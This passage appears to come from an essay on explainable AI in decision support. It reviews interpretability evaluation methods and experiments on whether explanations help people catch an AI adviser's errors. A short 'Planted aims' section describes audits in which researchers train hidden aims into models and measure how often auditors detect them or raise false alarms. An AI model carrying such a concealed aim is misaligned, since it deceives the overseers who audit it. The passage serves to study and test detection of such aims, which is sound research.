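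An exact weighting is often unnecessary. Vickers and colleagues recommend a prediction model if it performs best across the range of reasonable preferences. An adviser could likewise recommend an option outright only if it is best under every reasonable weighting. For the patient with a 15 per cent risk of illness, it could say that treatment makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed illness is more than 5.7 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. For the choice between the parent and the job, it could describe what each option would involve without ranking them.

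### Gaming and useful ambiguity

If a housing office announces that it gives priority to families with children, some applicants may falsely claim to have a child. Any published criterion can encourage such lies, and the usual remedy is to check the facts. The risk is much lower when an agency publishes how bad it considers each kind of error. Someone on probation in Philadelphia could not lower his risk score by learning that the city counted a missed offender as 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. An agency could therefore publish this ratio and still keep some of the signs of fraud or danger confidential, although people would then have a harder time contesting their scores.

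Officials may have a stronger reason to resist disclosure. Politicians who disagree about values can often agree on a decision if nobody asks them to explain it, and a minister who assigns a numerical value to a death can expect hostile press coverage. Vagueness also lets a judge make an exception without defending a general rule. These are advantages when people decide by themselves.

They mostly disappear when an adviser applies a threshold to thousands of cases. If the officials in Philadelphia had declined to name a ratio, the tool would still have sorted every new case by one that came from a programmer or a default setting. Officials could still keep their ratio secret, but then people on probation could not argue that 2.6 was too high.

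## How interpretability methods are tested

Whether an explanation works depends on what it is for. If a hospital were choosing between two kinds of explanation for the same AI adviser, Fok and Weld would ask whether a doctor can use each one to check the recommendation. People who want models examined from inside would ask whether it describes what really produced the recommendation, and London would ask whether patients do better. An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so a hospital needs to know which of them a vendor tested.

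*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) criticized much of the field for relying on "you'll know it when you see it" and sorted the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | People do the job the system is meant for | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation |
| People, simplified task | Volunteers do something easier that resembles the job | Lay people read an explanation and predict the model's output |
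| No people | Researchers calculate a stand-in for interpretability | Counting the rules in a model |

Tests with real users give the strongest evidence and cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how much a human colleague's explanation helps with the same task, as a baseline for the machine's explanation. Counting the rules in a model takes little effort, but the count is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shorter lists better.

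Simplified tasks can be a poor substitute for testing how well people use a model. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, the people who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output but no better at using the model.

### Predicting an AI and using one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the same explanations in a simplified task and a real one. In both, people looked at 24 photographs of meals while a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation showed four similar meals, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

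In the simplified task, 183 people knew the meals' true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, people judged the meals for themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Simplified task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
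| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who ran only the simplified task would have found the two explanations equally informative and chosen the one that showed similar meals because people liked it. That would have been the better choice, but only by luck. A developer who ran the real task and relied on people's ratings would have chosen the explanation that listed ingredients, even though people missed more of the AI's errors when they used it.

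Buçinca and colleagues think results differed between the simplified and real tasks because the simplified task takes more effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. Asking people to think aloud seems to have made them look more closely. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, the same preference found in the simplified task.

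The participants were lay people judging photographs of food, so the figures themselves won't transfer to a hospital, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. People who saw explanations got 74 per cent of the meals right, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw only recommendations. The AI alone would have got 75 per cent right.

### Scrambling the model

Many tests of feature attributions involve no people. The best known are now history, but their logic applies to any explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map can explain a model only if it depends on the model. So they broke the model and looked at whether the map changed:

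1. Take a trained image model and draw a heat map for a photograph.
2. Replace the weights in the model's last layer with random numbers, and draw the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and so on, until the whole network is random and knows nothing.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new model until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its heat maps with those of a model trained on the correct ones. If the heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about the link between scans and diagnoses.

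Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when the network was completely random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. After the researchers had scrambled several parts of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the map no longer reliably distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from those that counted against it. A radiologist could easily take false reassurance from the outline of a lung in such a map.

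Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images, since guided backpropagation passed on specially constructed pictures with more than one object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both of Adebayo's tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for the task. It also describes a more direct test, which starts with a blurred image and restores the parts that the heat map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the model's prediction should recover quickly.

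### Two methods, two answers

Researchers can also compare attribution methods with one another. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a mortgage. One method lists overdue accounts, existing debt and income as the top three reasons, and another lists overdue accounts, postcode and age. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measure this kind of agreement as

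number of features in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k*,

which is 1/3 here. They have similar measures for whether the features come in the same order and push in the same direction.

In one study, researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one explanation and against it according to the other. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

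*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addressed disagreement between interpretability methods by training models so that the methods agree more. This makes the data scientist's work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Some instability in feature rankings is unavoidable. Suppose income and credit limit rise and fall together so closely that a bank's model can use either. The bank trains the model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on credit limit. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one version and credit limit first for the other, a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. No ranking can meet all three requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general result. The bank could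 avoid the contradiction by reporting a tie, and it probably should, because a customer who hears in March that her income was decisive and in June that it was her credit limit will suspect that the explanations are made up.

### One attribution from opposite models

The most damaging result concerns what people infer from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies "complete" methods, whose scores add up to the difference between a given prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are complete.

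The problem is easiest to see with a model that uses only one fact. Completeness then leaves only one possible score:

attribution = prediction for this person − average prediction for the comparison group.

Suppose two models use only income to estimate the chance that a loan should be approved. The applicant earns £30,000. Half of the comparison group earns £20,000 and the other half earns £40,000.

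| Income | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 30% |

The average for the comparison group is 50 per cent in both models, so income gets a score of +10 points in both. But earning more would help the applicant in model A and hurt her in model B. If a loan officer sees "income +10" and tells her to come back after a pay rise, that is good advice under model A and bad advice under model B, and nothing on the screen shows the difference.

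Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this also happens with many features. They assume that the model is as flexible as an ordinary neural network and that the method is both complete and "linear", meaning that it scores each feature separately when the features don't interact. Under these assumptions, someone using the attribution alone can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the feature matters at all. They mention a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials whose researchers took scores near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival results, which such scores don't establish.

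The theorem describes the worst case, so a method may still do well on a particular model. But the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets, and plain gradients were often more reliable for questions about small changes. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. If the loan officer changes the income to £31,000 and runs the model again, she will see which way the output moves. Attributions may still be a quick guide to which facts are worth changing.

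### What an explanation is worth

None of these tests shows whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions. Guo and colleagues apply that standard by scoring the decisions people could make with and without the explanation.

In the main example, a doctor decides whether to biopsy a patient. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if healthy, and no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40 per cent of patients are ill.

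- With no information, a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.5, so the best possible score is 0.5.
- With perfect information, the doctor does a biopsy on exactly the 40 per cent who are ill. The score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.
- Now suppose that some sign flags 30 per cent of patients, and 80 per cent of those are ill. If she does a biopsy only on flagged patients, the score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59.

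The sign is therefore worth 0.09, out of a possible 0.2. In general, the best score that anyone can reach with information *V* is

R(*V*) = E*ᵥ*[ max*ₐ* E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ) ],

where *v* is what the doctor sees about a patient, *a* is her decision, *s* is the truth and *u* is the score. In words, she makes the best choice for each thing she might see, and the formula averages the results.

Guo and colleagues use such scores to define three values. To continue the example with invented figures, suppose a perfect reasoner could score 0.65 using everything in the patients' records. A real doctor scores 0.59 when she sees the AI's prediction without an explanation and 0.61 when she sees it with one.

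| Value | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | The most that anyone could gain from the information in each case | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 |
| Human-complementary | The part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture | 0.65 − 0.59 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | What people actually gain when they get the explanation | 0.61 − 0.59 = 0.02 |

No explanation could have added more than 0.06, so the gain of 0.02 is a third of what was possible.

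The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation at all, which may seem odd. The reason is that the computer calculates the explanation from the patient's record and the prediction. Someone who already has both, and has unlimited skill and time, could do the same calculation herself, so for her

R(record, prediction, explanation) = R(record, prediction).

By the same argument, a doctor who has everything the model had doesn't need the prediction either. A route drawn through a maze also adds nothing that isn't already in the maze, but it helps because people find it hard to work out the route themselves. So anyone who offers an explanation to a doctor with the full record is assuming that she can't make full use of that record. That assumption is usually safe, but a hospital can test it. A doctor who sees less than the model did might learn something new from the explanation.

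These values all depend on the scores, which are value judgements. If leaving a patient alone scores 0.5, a biopsy is worthwhile when the risk is above 50 per cent. If a more cautious hospital sets that score at 0.2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Patients without the sign still have a 23 per cent risk (16 out of 70), so the doctor should do a biopsy on everybody, and the sign has no value because it never changes her decision. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold when people disagree about the scores.

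Another test of the method used real hospital records, with chest X-rays and heart problems in place of the imaginary illness. The theoretic value was about 0.12. Similar past cases by themselves contained more useful information than attributions, but every kind of explanation contained much less than the full record. The human decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, so the test gives little evidence of what real doctors would gain.

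### Predicting which explanations will fail

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two experiments with real people. In the one on fake hotel reviews, people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left a lot of room for improvement. Highlighting words helped, and showing people similar reviews added 8 points.

The other experiment asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people hadn't already learned from the review, and their effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers could have used the calculation to predict this failure before running the experiment.

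This idea is attractive because a hospital could have a few doctors decide some old cases without explanations, and drop the project if there was little room for improvement. So far, however, the evidence comes from two experiments whose results were already known. Publishing such a prediction before running the trial would be more convincing.

### Kinds of evidence about a model's insides

Claims about a model's internal computations need their own tests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three rungs of the "causal ladder" devised by the statistician and computer scientist Judea Pearl. Auditors of a system that advises on liver transplants might, for example, find an internal feature that seems to represent alcohol misuse.

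| Rung | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the feature and the advice go together? | The feature is active in most cases where the advice is "no transplant" |
| Intervention | Does changing the feature change the advice? | Suppressing the feature makes "no transplant" less common |
| Counterfactual | Would this patient have received different advice? | The advice for this patient changes when auditors suppress the feature |

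Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't justify a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder finds one set of features that reconstructs the activations well, but this doesn't show that the set is unique or correct. Automatic descriptions of features can get high scores even when the underlying structure is random.

The patient cares about the third question, and Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic in one respect, because auditors can rerun a model on the same patient's data, which isn't possible with a treatment. But they can't easily tell whether they suppressed only the concept "alcohol misuse" or also something that usually goes with it, such as liver damage.

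Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example of this ambiguity. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as male, and one of its neurons is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is a man, nobody can tell whether the neuron stands for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or just for "male". To find out, researchers need examples in which the two don't occur together. Lee and colleagues also describe a feature linked to refusal that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. A hospital whose AI adviser reads clinical notes should therefore ask what kind of text the auditors used.

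### Models with a known answer

Researchers have a hard time checking an explanation of a model's internals when nobody knows the correct one. Some therefore build models around a mechanism they chose in advance. Tracr turns a program into a small network, and InterpBench is a collection of partly artificial models whose circuits (the sets of components and connections that do particular jobs) are known.

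In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench and four tasks in ordinary language models to check the usual way of grading circuits. To grade a circuit, researchers keep it intact and replace the signals from the rest of the network with averages, zeros or signals from another prompt. If the output hardly changes, the circuit gets a high "faithfulness" score.

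The researchers compared pairs of circuits of equal size, checking whether the circuit with the higher score also gave the same answer as the full model more often on new prompts. For circuits that automated methods had found in the ordinary language models, the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model less often in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Changing the scoring formula didn't solve the problem.

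The score is sometimes wrong, probably because the remaining components receive inputs they would never get in normal use, and some circuits happen to work better than others on these inputs. Geng and colleagues put back some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the score was wrong, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

Most of these errors were small when the replacement signals came from another prompt, and choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by 1 or 2 percentage points on average. Setting signals to zero gave much worse results. On a task about comparing years, with circuits the researchers had edited, the score then ranked the worse circuit higher in 53 per cent of pairs, lowering agreement by an average of 26 points. The measure of which circuit is "better" is also imperfect, because it compares answers, and a circuit can produce the right answers in a different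 way.

The tasks used in these tests are much easier than giving advice. In one, the model completes a sentence about who gave whom a drink, and the published circuit agreed with the full model 99 per cent of the time. In another, the model documents computer code, and agreement was 34 per cent. Researchers still disagree about the best circuit for a single word, so a reliable one for a treatment plan is unlikely soon.

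### Planted aims

In an auditing exercise, researchers know the answer because they train a flaw or a hidden aim into a model, then give the model to auditors to see whether they find it. In a small version modelled on a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, Guo and colleagues trained one model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor saw a prompt, one model's reply and up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, and had to say whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments.

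The three most important features contained nearly all the information needed for the best possible judgement, but the auditor left most of it unused. Three features improved the auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five improved it by 4.

The auditor, however, was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that had also written the feature descriptions. Human auditors might do much better, or might find the descriptions less helpful than Qwen did. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the auditor knew exactly which flaw to look for.

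Good exercises also need clean models, which have no hidden aim, to measure how often auditors raise a false alarm. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 advisers have a hidden aim, and that auditors detect 90 per cent of hidden aims but wrongly accuse 10 per cent of clean models. They will find 9 of the 10 and accuse 99 of the other 990, so only 9 of their 108 accusations, about 8 per cent, will be correct. A vendor's report is therefore incomplete if it gives the detection rate without the false alarm rate.

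### When AI does the interpreting

Large models have too many components for people to study by hand, so researchers increasingly use AI agents instead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designed its own experiments and described what each part of a circuit does. They compared its descriptions with those in six published analyses, and at first the agent looked competitive with the human experts.

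The comparison had several faults. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the parts of the best-known circuit and say what each one does, presumably because it had read the paper in training. The published answers weren't always right. Human researchers had named one component for attending to the previous word, but in a larger sample it gave that word most of its attention only 42 per cent of the time. And a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent, so the comparison could not show whether the agent had investigated well.

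Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results to find out whether Claude was relying on memory. The descriptions got much worse once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so Claude was using at least some of the evidence. They also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. By this measure, the experts' groupings of components were clearly better than random ones, though far from perfect.

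Another check is to rerun the research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that reruns a study's code instead of only reading the paper. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90 per cent failed at least one reproducibility check.

That figure overstates the problem, because many failures were as mundane as a missing software package and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. But some results did change. In one project, a measure of how well a circuit matched the model was 0.66 in the report and 0.72 in the rerun. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, plus 51 that they had missed. When it couldn't run the code, its agreement with the humans fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. A hospital that receives an audit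 as a written report is in the same position as a reviewer who doesn't run the code.

### What a buyer can ask for

A hospital or a regulator could already ask a vendor for several things:

- **A trial on the real decision.** The vendor should report how many of the adviser's errors doctors caught with the explanation and without it. Satisfaction ratings and tests of whether doctors can predict the adviser are no substitute.
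- **The room for improvement.** A short pilot without explanations would show how much doctors could still gain from the information in each case.
- **Details of any attributions.** These include the method, the comparison group and the results of scrambling this particular model. The vendor should also let staff change a fact and run the case again.
- **Interventions behind any claim about the model's insides.** Auditors should have changed the feature in question, compared the effect with that of random changes, and used text like the hospital's own.
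- **The auditors' record.** This means how many planted aims they have found and how many clean models they have wrongly accused.
- **Code and data** that an independent team can run.

These tests would not prove that the explanation of an ordinary recommendation is true and complete. Researchers can check an explanation against a known mechanism only when someone built the model around that mechanism, and nobody builds medical advisers that way. Success on small benchmark models is weak evidence that a method works on a large one. Auditors who have a good record of finding planted aims might still miss an aim that nobody planted or expected.

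A regulator could reasonably require evidence that an AI adviser's explanations help people catch its mistakes, but no vendor of a large language model could prove that every explanation is faithful.

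## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

In most experiments, people decide better with AI advice than without it, but adding an explanation makes little further difference. This matters to the dispute between London, who would let a hospital rely on a black box that tests well, and those who want advice to come with reasons. If explanations don't help people catch an adviser's mistakes, the only remaining case for requiring them is moral.

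### Pooling hundreds of experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put an experiment on X-rays and one on hotel reviews on the same scale, researchers convert each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation,

with a slight reduction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If AI advice raises the average to 75, *g* is 0.5.

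*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, all on generative AI. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers and shares almost no experiments with the earlier analysis.

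| Person and AI together, compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, up to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On the imaginary test, AI advice raises a person's score by five or six points, but the person and the AI together still score two to four points less than whichever of them does better alone. The estimate of that shortfall, −0.35, comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

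In the older experiments, a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is lower than if they had always agreed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, people are worst at catching the AI's errors on the tasks where they most need its advice.

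In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to them. In the 2026 analysis, however, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

Vaccaro and colleagues call this newer finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so some features will look important by chance. A p-value of 0.002 would still be significant after correcting for about two dozen tests, so a bigger problem may be that the analysis compares different experiments with each other. The experiments with explanations may also have had a more accurate AI or more motivated participants, and either could account for the larger gain.

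Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, mostly avoids this problem by using experiments that had their own comparison groups. Across 4,589 participants, people with explained advice did better than people with no advice (*g* = 0.52), but that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. When Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice, across 7,706 participants, *g* was 0.09, or less than one point on the imaginary test.

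Even that average may be too high, because *g* was 0.05 in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The kind of explanation made no significant difference: *g* was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The results became fairly consistent once Haag removed five unusual ones out of 68, so the small average is probably not due to large gains in some experiments cancelling out large losses in others.

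### Whether people had a chance to learn

One objection to the pooled results is that most experiments give people no way to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants saw about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told the right answers. A doctor who uses the same software for a year might learn that its explanations look odd just before it makes a mistake, but participants can't learn this from 30 cases without the answers.

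The reanalysis compared the pair with the better of the two alone:

| | Effects | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can also find out how reliable the AI is.

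This is plausible, but 24 effects is a small sample, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. No experiment in the 74 papers varied feedback, so the experiments with feedback may differ in other ways from those without it. Feedback also requires a task with a known answer, and explanations may work better on such tasks.

### More agreement, as many errors

Individual experiments can show whether people follow more of the right advice or reject more of the wrong advice, which pooled accuracy scores don't distinguish.

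Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, people judged 51 per cent of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone judged 87 per cent correctly. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing.

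The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or written reasons. In every condition, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the answer and confidence. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

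Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the runner-up answer whenever the AI was unsure, to give people a reason to disagree. This seemed to push people's agreement in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues tested written explanations from a newer model, GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI got 12 of the 16 right. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 16 per cent, which raised the chance of being right by about 3 percentage points.

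| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that people followed | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice that people overrode | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions | about 62% | about 65% |

People who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent. The small fall in overrides could be due to chance. The results are consistent with anything from a fall to about 31 per cent to a rise to about 44 per cent, so the experiment doesn't rule out that explanations helped people catch a few more errors.

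In the same experiment, half the participants could also see the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, as well as its overall verdict. They followed more of the correct advice than the other participants did, but overrode only 35.8 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9 per cent. People seem to have taken agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. A hospital that shows staff more of how an AI reached its advice could therefore make them worse at catching its errors.

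Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to improve people's decisions. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. All of them saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One group saw only the predictions, while the other three groups also saw neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations, respectively. Average accuracy was about the same in all four groups.

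People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations affected reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because they were so exaggerated, and they slowed people down.

Participants in this experiment learned the right answer after every case. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that explanations should help under these conditions, but they didn't. That doesn't refute the reanalysis, since there was no comparison group without feedback and each person had only 20 cases after a short practice. It is also hard to predict whether a particular student will pass, so even a good judgement often turns out wrong and feedback teaches people little.

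### People stop saying "I don't know"

AI advice can affect whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong.

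In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent, and the effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. When no money was at stake, people got 9.2 per cent of the questions right with the AI and 27.5 per cent without it, so those with the AI must have given up some answers that they would have got right by themselves. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without.

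The AI that Marcoccia and colleagues tested was nearly always wrong, which is unusual for an adviser, and they accept that people might behave differently with a better one. It also gave brief answers without explanations. But if a bare answer is enough to stop people from admitting that they don't know, a fluent justification is unlikely to restore their doubts. Doctors who admit they don't know often order a test or call a specialist, so losing that admission could be worse than an ordinary mistake.

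### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

These results fit together if one counts agreement with right and wrong advice separately, as in the earlier example of 100 cases. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of an explanation on accuracy is

change in accuracy = *p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *W*,

where *p* is the adviser's accuracy, *R* is the increase in how often people follow right advice, and *W* is the increase in how often they follow wrong advice. In the used-car experiment this gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 points.

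Suppose an explanation only makes people more willing to follow advice, so that the share they follow rises by 5 percentage points whether the advice is right or wrong.

| Adviser's accuracy | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | +4.5 points |
| 75% | +2.5 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | −2.5 points |

People's judgement hasn't improved in any row. The explanation seems to help when the adviser is good and to harm when it is bad, so researchers who report only accuracy will disagree about whether explanations work. If *W* is larger than *R*, as it may have been in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the gain and loss in accuracy can cancel out even when the adviser is fairly good. For example, if an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow 3 percentage points more of its right advice and 7 points more of its wrong advice, their accuracy doesn't change.

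This would also explain why experiments with explanations show larger gains over people working alone. Someone who agrees more and more often with a good adviser ends up as accurate as the adviser but no more accurate, though that may still be a big improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues report this link only for gains over people alone, not for gains over the better of the person and the AI.

If explanations only make people agree with the adviser more often, London has the stronger practical argument. A hospital could get the same gain by telling its doctors to follow the adviser more often, and it would then be choosing that reliance deliberately. Doctors who agree more often would also catch fewer errors, which defeats the purpose of having them check.

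Some explanations help people catch errors. In the maze experiments, a highlighted route reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes because anyone could see when it crossed a wall. Raw evidence may also affect people's reliance on an AI differently from an explanation of that evidence. Sun (2026) reports in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that, in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who used the documents relied on the AI less, while people who used its explanations relied on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to open the documents. Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation is useful if it makes an error easy to see.

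### Deciding first

People who answer before they see the advice can compare it with their own answer. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices, a visible formula no longer misled people who had first made their own estimates. But answering first doesn't always protect people from bad advice. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers when it was right.

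Everyone in that experiment decided before seeing the advice, so it can't show how much deciding first helped. The drawback is clearer, since the person has to do the whole task before getting any help and so saves no time. Research cited by Mishra and colleagues found that designs that force people to think before accepting advice reduce overreliance but demand more effort. An overworked clinic might let staff type in a token first answer.

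### Showing uncertainty

Chen and colleagues also compared several aids that people saw after the AI's suggestion. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy, but having the AI ask reflective questions or inviting people to give feedback did not. The researchers suspect that these last two aids took too much effort and made people suspicious of good advice. With only 18 people for each aid, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

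A confidence score is easy to display and quick to read, and in experiments by Bansal and colleagues it worked as well as a full explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. They also cite a comparison of ways to improve people's reliance on language models, in which permanent disclaimers tended to help, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed people down. The 2024 meta-analysis found no overall benefit from showing confidence, possibly because many of the scores were poorly calibrated or stayed high when the AI was wrong. GPT-6 Sol's confidence usually stayed high when it answered medical questions incorrectly.

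### Paying people to think

Following bad advice can be a sensible choice for the person who does it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Suppose someone gains a reward *γ* for a right answer, loses *β* for a wrong one, and pays a cost in effort *λ* if she works out the answer herself. She gains by accepting the AI's answer whenever

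*P*(AI is right) ≥ *P*(she is right) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

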